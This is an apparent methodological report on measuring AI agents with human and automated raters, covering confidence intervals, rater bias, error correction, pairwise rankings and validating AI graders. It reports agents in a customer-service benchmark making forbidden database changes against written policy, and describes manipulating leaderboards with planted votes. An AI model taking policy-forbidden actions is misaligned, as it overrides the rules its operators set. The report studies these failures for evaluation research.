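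Justifications are the hardest part to clean before release. A lawyer might write, "We lost a case over this clause in March", which is a good reason for a rating but could also help identify the lawyer. A justification can also reveal part of the test, for example if a rater describes what a private RLI brief asked for. The agent's record may contain personal data too, such as a customer's name and booking. Someone has to read all of this text before it is released. If that is too much work, the evaluator can publish the scores and labels for every run, and the justifications for only a checked sample.

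Raters should know about the release before they start. Some will write more carefully, and a few may become less willing to fail a famous company's agent.

### What reporting standards ask for

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, issued *Best Practice*, its guidance for independent evaluators. The guidance covers automated evaluations but not the interpretation of results or tests of agents, although it notes that many of its recommendations also apply to agent tests.

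Under the guidance, evaluators should keep the full logs of both the model and any automated grader, and record the model version, the settings and the exact version of the code. They should mark each log as a debugging, development or final run, which also keeps pilot runs out of the score. They should report results with a measure of uncertainty and state how they combined several scores into one. They should also compare an automated grader with human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance uses those human judgements as the standard for checking the grader but gives little advice on how to obtain good ones. For more detail on most technical points, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

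Other standards cover the raters in more detail. Under STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers who use human graders should describe the graders and the grading process. The Human Evaluation Datasheet, a more detailed questionnaire for research on language technology, covers how many people rated, whether they were experts, how they were recruited and trained, what question and scale they used, and how closely they agreed. Most of these details would fit on one page of an evaluation report.

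The table below applies the main items to two evaluations. One is RLI's July 2026 round, which used human raters. In the other, the developers of Inspect Evals ran GPT-5 on the GDPval tasks from Patwardhan and colleagues and submitted the results to OpenAI's automated grader.

| Item | RLI, July 2026 | GPT-5 on GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and settings | Models, time limit and budgets given | Low reasoning effort, tools described |
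| Missing runs | 22 for Fable 5, not mentioned in the newsletter | 1 of 220, with the reason (a timeout) |
| Who or what graded | Scale AI's raters, three per project | GPT-5 with tools, three times per deliverable |
| Treatment of ties | Equal quality counts as a success | Not explained |
| Agreement | 94.4%, measured in 2025 | Not given |
| Uncertainty | None on the leaderboard | ±6.2 points |
| Automated grader compared with people | Yes: 17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5 | Only through OpenAI's official score |

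RLI lacks a figure for rater agreement for 2026 and a confidence interval for each agent. Calculating both would take an afternoon, because the raters' verdicts already exist.

The GDPval run has a more serious problem, which is that its score for GPT-5 (47.3%) is 12.7 points above OpenAI's official score (34.6% including ties). That gap is well outside the run's margin of 6.2 points. The margin itself is plausible, because 219 independent yes-or-no results would give about 6.6. Treating all 657 gradings as independent would have given a misleading 3.8. The run's developers were open about what they did and published the deliverables.

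The grader may be too lenient, especially as GPT-5 was grading its own work. The agent also had different tools from those in OpenAI's tests, so its deliverables may really have been better. Experts could settle this by rating a random sample of the published deliverables. If they pass about 47%, the grader is probably accurate and the tools explain the gap. If they pass about 35%, the grader is too lenient.

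## How rating errors and small samples affect the score

An agent's score would differ on another set of tasks, even if every rater were right. Manus's 2.5% on RLI is 6 successes in 240 projects, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 5.3%. The true rate could therefore be about half or twice the published one.

### Six passes out of 240

The textbook interval for a success rate p from n runs is

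p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For Manus, this gives 0.5% to 4.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed 2 projects, it gives −0.3% to 2.0%, which includes impossible negative success rates. The formula assumes the error follows a symmetrical bell curve, which is a poor approximation when successes are rare. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The intervals below use a method that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It finds all the true rates compatible with the observed number of successes.

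| Agent | Successes out of 240 | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 0.2% to 3.0% |
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% |

Two agents can differ clearly even if their intervals overlap. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 7.5 percentage points, and the margin of error on that difference would be 5.8 points if their results were independent. But both agents attempted the same projects, which usually makes the comparison more precise because both tend to pass the easy ones. If Fable 5 passed 14 of the 20 projects that Opus 4.8 passed, the margin of error would fall to 4.4 points.

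The ranking of the 2025 agents is much less certain. Manus came first and Gemini came last, but if Manus passed both of the projects that Gemini passed, their results differ on only four projects, all in Manus's favour. If the two agents were equally good, all four would still favour the same agent by chance one time in eight.

These intervals describe how much the score might vary across other projects of the same kind. They don't account for the kinds of work RLI leaves out, or for raters who tend to err in one direction.

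### Nine judgements of one task

GDPval has nine judgements for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. If these were independent, the margin of error around a 50% win rate would be 2.2 points. But judgements of the same task tend to agree, because the model does better on some tasks than others. If all nine always agreed, the evaluation would contain only 220 independent results, and the margin would be 6.6 points.

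The true margin lies between the two. An evaluator can estimate it with the same bootstrap used for agreement coefficients, resampling whole tasks and keeping all nine judgements of each task together. Resampling the 1,980 judgements individually would give a misleadingly small margin of 2.2 points.

With nine judgements per task, ignoring that they are grouped by task can make the margin of error up to √9 = 3 times too small. Larger groups can cause larger errors. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for cases in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones.

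An interval's meaning also depends on what the program resamples. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated intervals for GDPval's agreement figures by resampling the grades for each deliverable while keeping the tasks fixed. Those intervals show how agreement might vary with other grades of the same work, but not with other tasks.

Resampling usually understates the uncertainty when there are only a few tasks, such as ten, because every resample reuses those same few. For grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* describes a Bayesian alternative that gives each task its own success rate.

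### Another task or another rater

Judgements vary for several reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and raters differ about the same deliverable. With T tasks, R runs per task and K ratings per run, the variance of the average score is roughly

V_task / T + V_run / (T × R) + V_rating / (T × R × K)

Adding tasks reduces all three terms, while adding raters reduces only the last. Suppose differences between tasks account for 20% of the variance in single GDPval judgements, differences between runs for 15%, and differences between ratings of the same run for 65%. The 65% matches the rough estimate of 0.35 for GDPval's corrected agreement, but the split between tasks and runs is a guess. Near a 50% win rate, 1,980 judgements would then give these margins:

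| Tasks | Runs per task | Ratings per run | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 9 | 4.3 |
| 220 | 3 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 220 | 9 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 660 | 1 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 1,980 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |

If ratings were the only expense, the best plan would be to rate as many tasks as possible once each. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues recommend this for ranking machine translation systems on a fixed budget in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). They simulated many small evaluations from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators and checked how often repeating an evaluation gave the same ranking.

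New tasks cost money too, though. With one run per task, the most efficient number of ratings per task is

√( (V_rating / (V_task + V_run)) × (cost of a task / cost of a rating) )

Patwardhan and colleagues value the professional's work on an average GDPval task at $361 and an expert's review of a deliverable at $86. With the variances assumed above, the formula gives 2.8 for a test of a single agent, so about three ratings per task would be best. If ten agents share the tasks, each agent's share of the $361 is about $36, and the formula gives 0.9, or about one rating per task. For a benchmark of many agents, money is therefore better spent on more tasks than on more ratings per task, apart from some repeated ratings to measure agreement.

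Extra runs matter most when an agent is inconsistent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested many agent configurations repeatedly on four tasks. In 42% of the configuration-task combinations, the agent finished the task in some runs but not in others. On the most variable task, this share was 72%. An evaluator who ran each combination only once would have attributed some results to the configuration that were due to chance.

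Rating more tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of raters, but adding raters does. Suppose three lawyers each rate a third of an agent's lease summaries, and the pass rates that different lawyers give the same work have a standard deviation of 5 points. The choice of lawyers alone then adds a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 5 / √3 = 5.7 points, however many leases they rate.

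*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in 22 agent benchmarks, though it studied scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools, rather than human raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of rankings was at least 0.935 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold. For the models themselves, it was between 0.148 and 0.841, because some models did better with one scaffold than another. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because most of the benchmarks included only two or three scaffolds.

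If every rater judges every agent, a rater who is strict with all of them doesn't change the ranking, but a rater's particular liking for one agent's style affects it. Only more raters can average out that preference.

Evaluators can estimate all of these variances by fitting a multilevel model to the individual ratings. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, recommends such models for benchmark results. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed one called HiBayES for data in which repeated attempts are grouped by question and questions are grouped by subject area.

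### When some labels are wrong

Wrong labels don't simply cancel out. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the raters label as successes, and specificity is the share of true failures that they label as failures. The rate they observe is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose final labels have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. If the agent succeeds in 2% of its runs, the raters correctly pass 1.8% of all runs and wrongly pass another 2.9%, so the score is 4.7% and more than half of the apparent successes are failures. If the agent later succeeds in 40% of its runs, the raters correctly pass 36% of all runs and wrongly pass another 1.8%, so the score is 37.8%. The score therefore rises about eightfold when the true success rate rises twentyfold.

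Wrong passes and wrong rejections balance at a true rate of 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.10) = 23%. The score is too high below that rate and too low above it. The last column of this table shows the effect of rechecking every pass and removing all the wrong ones.

| True success rate | Score | Score after re-examining passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| 23% | 23.0% | 20.7% |
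| 40% | 37.8% | 36.0% |
| 80% | 72.6% | 72.0% |

Re-examining passes makes most of these scores less accurate, but it preserves the ratios between them, so the rise from 1.8% to 36% is again twentyfold. Re-examining also takes little work when there are few passes. Mazeika and colleagues re-examined all of RLI's passes because wrong passes would distort their estimate of how much money the agents could save.

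RLI's final labels seem to include few false passes. With a specificity of 0.97, raters would have passed about 43 of the six agents' 1,440 deliverables in 2025 even if every one had been a failure. The published rates add up to only 25 passes, so the final labels' specificity must have been higher than 0.97.

### Correcting the score

If the evaluator knows the error rates, they can turn the formula round:

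true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a score of 37.8%, this gives (0.378 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 40%. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to automated graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and the algebra is the same for human raters.

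To estimate the error rates, the evaluator needs some runs with labels that are more trustworthy than the ordinary ones, for example from a senior lawyer who has a whole morning for each lease. This sample adds uncertainty of its own. With n rated runs, m₁ known successes and m₀ known failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

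where p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. Suppose the evaluator has 240 rated runs and estimates the error rates from 100 known successes and 100 known failures. The score of 37.8% has a margin of 6.1 points, and the corrected 40% has a margin of 7.9. That is a fair price for removing the bias.

The correction is of little use when the agent rarely succeeds. It lowers the 4.7% success rate to 2.0%, with a margin of 4.9 points, so the true rate could be zero. About 60% of the variance in this estimate comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so the evaluator should add known failures to the sample, which are easy to find when nearly every run fails. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten known successes and ten known failures, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest of the sample between the two. They also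 adjust the formula for small samples, because otherwise an evaluator who finds no rating errors among 20 known failures would treat the specificity as exactly 1.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* combines this correction with resampling. The 2026 study used an AI model to classify whether pairs of points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study calculated the interval by repeating three steps 10,000 times: drawing 82 papers with replacement, drawing new values for the two error rates, and applying the correction. An evaluator of agents could use the same method, drawing tasks instead of papers.

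### Where the correction breaks down

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which measures how well raters tell successes from failures. This value is 1 for perfect raters and 0 for raters who guess, in which case the correction can't be calculated. Dividing by 0.87 multiplies the variance by 1.3, and dividing by 0.3 multiplies it by 11. The corrected rate can also be negative. If an agent scores 2.5% and the evaluator assumes a specificity of 0.97, the corrected rate is −0.6%. The evaluator can report this as zero, but should also suspect that the assumed specificity is wrong.

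A more serious problem arises when raters make different errors with different agents. Suppose agents A and B both succeed in 40% of their runs, but B's failures look more like successes, so raters recognise only 85% of them, compared with 97% of A's. A scores 37.8% and B scores 45%. If the evaluator corrects both scores using error rates measured only on A's work, A's rate becomes 40% and B's becomes 48.3%. The correction widens B's false lead from 7.2 to 8.3 percentage points while making the result look more scientific.

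An AI judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), an AI judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In one of the paper's comparisons, applying the same error rates to both models ranked the worse one higher, with high confidence.

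Measuring the error rates separately for each agent avoids this bias but requires more trusted labels and can leave the comparison undecided. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two test conditions separately and obtained an interval for their difference from −14.6 to +19.7 points. In another comparison from the same study, changing seven of 600 labels would have erased the difference. Even without knowing any error rates, an evaluator can count how many labels would have to change to remove the lead and consider whether the raters could plausibly have made that many mistakes.

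### Rankings from pairwise votes

When raters compare agents directly, evaluators usually turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each agent i gets a strength s_i, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

A program looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Elo points express these strengths on a different scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

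Suppose agent A beats agent B in 75 of 100 comparisons. Those are odds of 3 to 1, which put A 400 × log₁₀(3) = 191 points ahead of B. If B beats agent C with odds of 2 to 1, B is 120 points ahead of C. The model then predicts that A beats C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, although no rater has compared them. This is useful when there are too many agents to compare every pair, but it requires describing each agent with a single number. If C is good at the tasks on which A fails, and beats A half the time, no set of scores can match all three results, and the fitted scores are a compromise between them.

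RLI's Elo scores may contain such a compromise. Mazeika and colleagues set the human professionals at 1,000 points, and Manus has 509. This gap implies that Manus would beat a professional about 5.6% of the time, but the raters found its work at least as good in only 2.5% of projects, which is its automation rate. The two measures also rank agents differently. ChatGPT agent was fifth by automation rate but third by Elo, 13 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 13-point lead means winning 52% of direct comparisons, and if two agents are compared on 240 projects, the margin of error is about 44 points.

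How ties are counted can matter more than such gaps. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Suppose A wins 50 comparisons against B, ties 40 and loses 10. A leads by 147 points (odds of 70 to 30) if ties are counted this way, and by 280 points (odds of 50 to 10) if they are dropped. RLI also records a tie when its three raters each give a different answer, even if only one of them thought the agents were equal.

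Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, publishes Bradley–Terry scores converted to the range of Elo points, as *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out. Chess players' Elo ratings change after every game, so recent games count more. Chatbot Arena weights every vote equally, regardless of when users cast it, because it assumes that the models don't change.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the ranking to confirm the change.

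In both removed votes, a leading model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets strongly affect scores in the Bradley–Terry model, because a vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down with a weight of 0.95, while a win pulls it up with a weight of only 0.05.

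This is less alarming than it sounds. If removing two of 57,477 votes can change the order of the top two models, those models were practically tied, and nobody would remove the two most damaging votes by accident. Huang and colleagues also found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games could change the top team in a ranking of NBA teams. Game results don't come from careless voters, so the sensitivity must come at least partly from close competition.

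MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, was the most robust of the AI rankings. Changing which model ranked first required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions are a likely reason. But the gap between the top two models also affects robustness, so this comparison doesn't show how much the experts contributed.

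Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the test on seven datasets and also tried adding and reversing votes. On the Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine changed which model ranked first. Huang and colleagues needed only two removals, so these counts are not necessarily the minimum. Changing 30 random votes barely affected the overall order.

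Oyarhoseini and colleagues then applied a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the other by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, though in some datasets changing less than 5% of the votes was still enough. *Leaderboard Hacking* notes that the extent of the concerns about LMArena is debated and refers to a response from LMArena. A leaderboard could avoid much of the problem by listing models with overlapping intervals as tied, although Huang and colleagues found that removing a few votes can also change rankings based on intervals.

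Confidence intervals do not protect against deliberate manipulation, where someone chooses which votes to add. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, changed the top ranks.

### A strict lawyer and a lenient one

In an invented example, two lawyers rate 100 lease summaries from each of two agents. The strict lawyer rates most of agent A's summaries and then goes on holiday, so the lenient lawyer rates most of agent B's.

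| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict lawyer | 36 of 80 usable (45%) | 7 of 20 usable (35%) |
| Lenient lawyer | 15 of 20 usable (75%) | 52 of 80 usable (65%) |
| Total | 51 of 100 (51%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |

Both lawyers passed a larger share of A's summaries than B's, even though B's overall pass rate is 8 points higher. If each lawyer's pass rates count equally, A scores (45 + 75) / 2 = 60% and B scores (35 + 65) / 2 = 50%, which puts A 10 points ahead.

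That lead has a margin of error of 16 points, so A may not be better. The margin is this wide partly because the assignment was uneven, which left two of the four pass rates based on only 20 summaries each. If each lawyer had rated 50 summaries from each agent, the margin would have been 13 points. With four times as many summaries in the original proportions, it would be 8 points, and A's lead would be clear.

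With many raters and tasks, evaluators can use the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Linacre published in 1989. In the notation of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), it is

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − λ_j − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability of a score of k, θ_n is the ability of person or agent n, δ_i is the difficulty of task i, λ_j is the severity of rater j, and τ_k is the threshold for moving from score k − 1 to k. In the example of the two lawyers, if we ignore differences between leases, the model estimates that A's ability is about 0.45 higher than B's and that the strict lawyer's severity is about 1.27 higher than the lenient one's. Changing the lawyer therefore affects a summary's chances of a higher score almost three times as much as changing the agent.

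A simpler correction subtracts each rater's average from their ratings, and often also divides by the standard deviation. Doing both gives a z-score, which Riley and colleagues recommend only weakly because it helps most in badly designed studies. In the example, subtracting the averages puts A ahead by only 6.4 points instead of 10. The strict lawyer's average is based mostly on A's better summaries, so subtracting it removes some of A's real advantage. Riley and colleagues mainly advise having the same rater judge every system's output for a given input and giving all raters equal shares of the work.

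All of these corrections assume that the strict lawyer is equally strict with both agents and that this strictness doesn't change over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises common versions of the model for this assumption, because severity can depend on whose work a rater is judging and on the order of the ratings. More flexible versions exist, but they need more data. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the original model to hate speech labels, argues that when the model fits poorly, researchers should re-examine the items, the raters and the concept being measured rather than change the model.

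The correction for the two lawyers is possible only because each rated some work from both agents. If the strict lawyer had rated only A's summaries and the lenient one only B's, nobody could tell from the ratings whether a difference in scores came from the agents or the lawyers. Some software would still produce an estimate, but it would rest on the program's built-in assumptions. The evaluator would have to ask the strict lawyer to rate some of B's summaries.

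## Using human ratings to check automated graders

Few evaluators can afford to have experts rate every run of every new model. Many therefore have people rate only a sample of runs, then compare those ratings with an automated grader's. If they agree closely enough, the grader rates all the other runs, so the published score depends on human ratings only indirectly.

Online-Mind2Web is a public ranking of agents that use websites. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University research group that maintains it, tells developers to score their agents with WebJudge, a grader that runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. WebJudge agrees with people on 85.7% of verdicts on average. The success rates it gives agents differ from those based on human ratings by 3.8%, because wrong passes and wrong failures mostly cancel out. Developers can score a new agent without anyone rating its runs, but this assumes that WebJudge makes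 the same errors on those runs as on the ones people rated.

### Four ways to score a customer-service agent

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how well an automated grader matches other methods on tau2-bench. In this benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated airline or shop customer and can change the company's database, but must follow a written policy. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, attempted each of 90 tasks three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,160 runs. One condition had no safeguards against forbidden database changes, and the other three had increasingly strict ones.

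Im then scored every run in four ways:

- The benchmark's own program compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones.
- An automated grader, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and decides whether the agent succeeded.
- The same grader does this again with the company's policy in its prompt.
- A very simple program checks only whether the agent changed the database in a task that called for a change, or left it alone in a task that did not.

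In one run, the agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request, although the policy forbade it. The conversation ended politely and the grader passed the run, but both programs failed it.

When the grader judged the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it matched the benchmark's program on only 56.2% of runs, because it passed 2,065 of the 2,160 runs, including 929 of the 1,007 that the program failed. A grader that passed every run would have matched the program on 53.4%. The high pass rate also makes consistent verdicts more likely, since two sets of random verdicts with the same pass rate would agree about 90% of the time.

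These figures don't show whether the grader or the program was right, so Im had two people label 120 of the runs. Im chose the 120 to cover the different conditions and patterns of disagreement, then weighted the results to represent all 2,160. For each run, the raters answered yes or no on whether the agent handled the request correctly (task correctness), whether it kept to the policy (policy compliance), and whether it changed the data when it should have, and only then (commitment correctness). They saw the policy, the conversation and the changes to the data, but no automated verdicts.

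Before the labelling began, an audit found that long outputs from the agent's tools were cut off in the material given to raters, and Im corrected this. A similar fault had already affected the safeguards. In one run, a safeguard repeatedly rejected a valid order change because it never received the part of the text that gave the order's status. Overall, the safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, which occurred in 11.1% of runs without safeguards.

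The two raters agreed much better on some questions than on others:

| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task correctness | 84.2% | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Policy compliance, first round | 65.0% | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Policy compliance, second round | 74.2% | 0.306 | 0.595 |
| Commitment correctness | 75.0% | 0.477 | 0.526 |

After the first round, the raters met once to discuss the policy question. They decided that an agent complies if the final state complies, even if the agent broke a rule along the way. They then independently relabelled all 120 runs on this question. Raw agreement rose by nine points, but kappa fell slightly because both raters now said "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. Reporting only AC1 would have shown a large improvement. This definition also changed what the label means, because an agent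 that breaks a rule and repairs the damage now gets the same label as one that never broke it.

### What the labels can support

The raters settled their remaining disagreements by discussing them. The next table shows how often each method matched the final labels, and how often a rule that always answers "yes" would have matched them.

| Method | Task correctness | Policy compliance | Commitment correctness |
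|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's program | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Simple program | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Grader | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Grader with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Always "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

On task correctness, the grader did only slightly better than the rule of always answering "yes". It wrongly passed 39.9% of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8%. Errors in the human labels can't explain such a large imbalance, since the raters agreed on 84.2% of runs before any discussion. On those 101 runs, the benchmark's program scored 27.9 points higher than the grader, a larger gap than on all 120 runs.

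On policy compliance, no method beat answering "compliant" every time, but the labels are too unreliable to show that automated methods can't judge compliance. If 20% of the final labels were wrong, and those errors were independent of the grader's, a perfect grader would match only 80% of the labels. A grader that is right 90% of the time would match 74%, and one that is right 75% of the time would match 65%. With 120 runs, the margin of error is about nine points, so a good grader and a mediocre one would be hard to tell apart.

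For the same reason, Im does not rank the four methods on policy compliance. These labels also cannot correct a grader's compliance score, because correcting for sensitivity and specificity requires labels that are more trustworthy than the grader. No one has yet shown that any of these methods can judge compliance on this benchmark.

The two raters were Im and a colleague at the same company. They settled 80 of the 360 labels between themselves, including about a quarter of the policy labels. Im had also designed the simple program, and the question about commitment correctness is close to what it checks, which may have favoured the program. Im released the original labels, so outsiders can check the decisions or label the same runs again.

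The main grader, GPT-4.1-mini, was also a small model from 2025. Im gave the 120 runs to a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which matched the labels for task correctness in 73.7% of runs. In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent had made a forbidden change. GPT-4.1-mini had passed all 11, and Sol passed six. When Im added the policy to Sol's prompt, Sol passed none of the 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the raters considered right on all three questions, up from 11 without the policy. An evaluator who changes a grader's prompt therefore needs to check the grader against human ratings again.

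### A grader tuned to older agents

The Center for AI Safety built an automated grader for RLI. The grader is an AI agent that opens the professional's deliverable and the tested agent's deliverable in real applications, then decides whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The developers tuned the grader on four older agents, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Human raters had passed 3.3% of these agents' projects, and the developers adjusted a single threshold until the grader passed about the same share.

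When tested on newer models, the grader overrated both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% (43 projects), compared with 6.25% (15 projects) from human raters, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8% (45 projects), compared with 8.33% (20 projects).

The match on the older agents was weak evidence because tuning the threshold had made the totals equal. The grader and the people could still have passed entirely different projects, and a program that passed a random 3.3% of projects would have matched just as well.

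The grader also wrongly passed a larger share of GPT-5.5's failures than of the older agents' failures. It passed only about 3% of the older agents' projects, rightly or wrongly, so it can't have wrongly passed much more than 3% of their failures. With GPT-5.5, it wrongly passed at least 28 of 225 failures, or 12%, probably because the newer models' failures look more like finished work. Correcting GPT-5.5's score with the older error rates would have lowered it from 17.9% to about 15% at best, which is still more than twice the figure from human ratings.

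The grader ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between its scores and theirs (1 would mean identical order). If this covers only the six models that the Center names, the result is less impressive, because a grader that put the two new models on top in the right order and ordered the other four at random would reach 0.71 on average. The Center recommends the grader for tracking relative progress but not for measuring how much work agents can do.

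Programs that check fixed rules can err in the other direction, by failing runs that people judge successful. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) contains 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks. Experts reviewed each run for success, side effects and needless repetition, and the paper used their reviews to test 12 AI models as graders. No model was best on every benchmark. The benchmarks' own rule-based programs counted fewer successes than the experts did, presumably because an agent can complete a task in a way the rules don't cover. In Im's study, too, the benchmark's program wrongly failed more runs (11.2%) than it wrongly passed (7.0%). The success rate it reported was still within about four points of the human one, because the two kinds of error largely offset each other.

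### Do graders agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

Evaluators often judge a grader by comparing its agreement with people to the agreement between two people. Besides GDPval, four recent studies allow this comparison:

- Li, Paik and Sui (2026), in *LocalLSTC*, had two AI researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol read 185 runs by agents that operate a desktop computer. They looked for lasting mistakes in how the agent managed the task, such as stopping too early or repeating a step that had failed.
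- Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected success labels for 931 runs by agents that operate a phone. Nine graduate students did the labelling, with two to four per run.
- Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, sorted descriptions of agents' behaviour from research papers into 10 broad and 46 narrower categories.
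- Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, did not study agent runs. Two human raters and five AI models judged whether later astronomy papers had answered 90 research questions, most of them generated automatically.

| Study | Measure | Person and person | Person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues (GDPval) | Raw agreement, half credit for a tie | 70.8% | 65.7% |
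| Li, Paik and Sui | Kappa, any lasting mistake | 0.751 | 0.632 and 0.637 |
| Gao and colleagues | Kappa, broad categories | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Gao and colleagues | Kappa, narrower categories | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Wang and colleagues | Raw agreement | 88.4% | 90.9% (best grader, against the final label) |
| Mao | Kappa | 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.26 (with the professional rater) |

GDPval's grader agrees with experts only about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other, but chance accounts for much of the agreement in both cases. Under the assumptions that gave the experts a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.35, the grader's would be about 0.24. The grader runs on GPT-5, and it agreed less well with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues relate this to evidence that models favour their own answers. They also left out 12 of the 220 tasks because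 the grader, which had no internet access, could run only Python code and handled sounds other than speech poorly, couldn't grade them reliably. The grader's 65.7% agreement with experts therefore excludes the tasks least suited to it.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same favouritism and didn't find it. Their Qwen-based grader was stricter with failed runs by an agent from its own model family, and their grader based on GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference. Favouritism may depend on the task, or on whether the grader can recognise its own style in the material it grades, since a phone screen shows less of that style than a written report does.

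The desktop study shows why the direction of disagreement matters. The two people found a lasting mistake in 50% and 53% of the runs. The precision and recall that Li, Paik and Sui report imply that GPT-5.6 Sol found one in about 65%. It caught nearly all the mistakes that either person marked and added many more. Li, Paik and Sui then use the model's labels to compare agents, and report such mistakes in 41.7% of their own agent's runs and an average of 63.7% for four others. Both figures are probably too high. The comparison still holds if the model is equally strict with all five agents, but we can't tell whether it is, because the agreement figures combine results from all the agents.

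Gao and colleagues measured agreement on only 20 sentences. The difference between 0.87 and 0.74 comes down to two or three of them.

### When models agree with each other

Mao's result is the most worrying. A non-expert, who had written one set of the questions, and a commissioned professional team each chose among four labels, from "answered" to "not addressed", and their kappa was only 0.17. Every model agreed with the professionals at least as well as the non-expert did. But the labels were too vague for anyone to apply consistently, so this comparison doesn't show that the models were ready to replace people.

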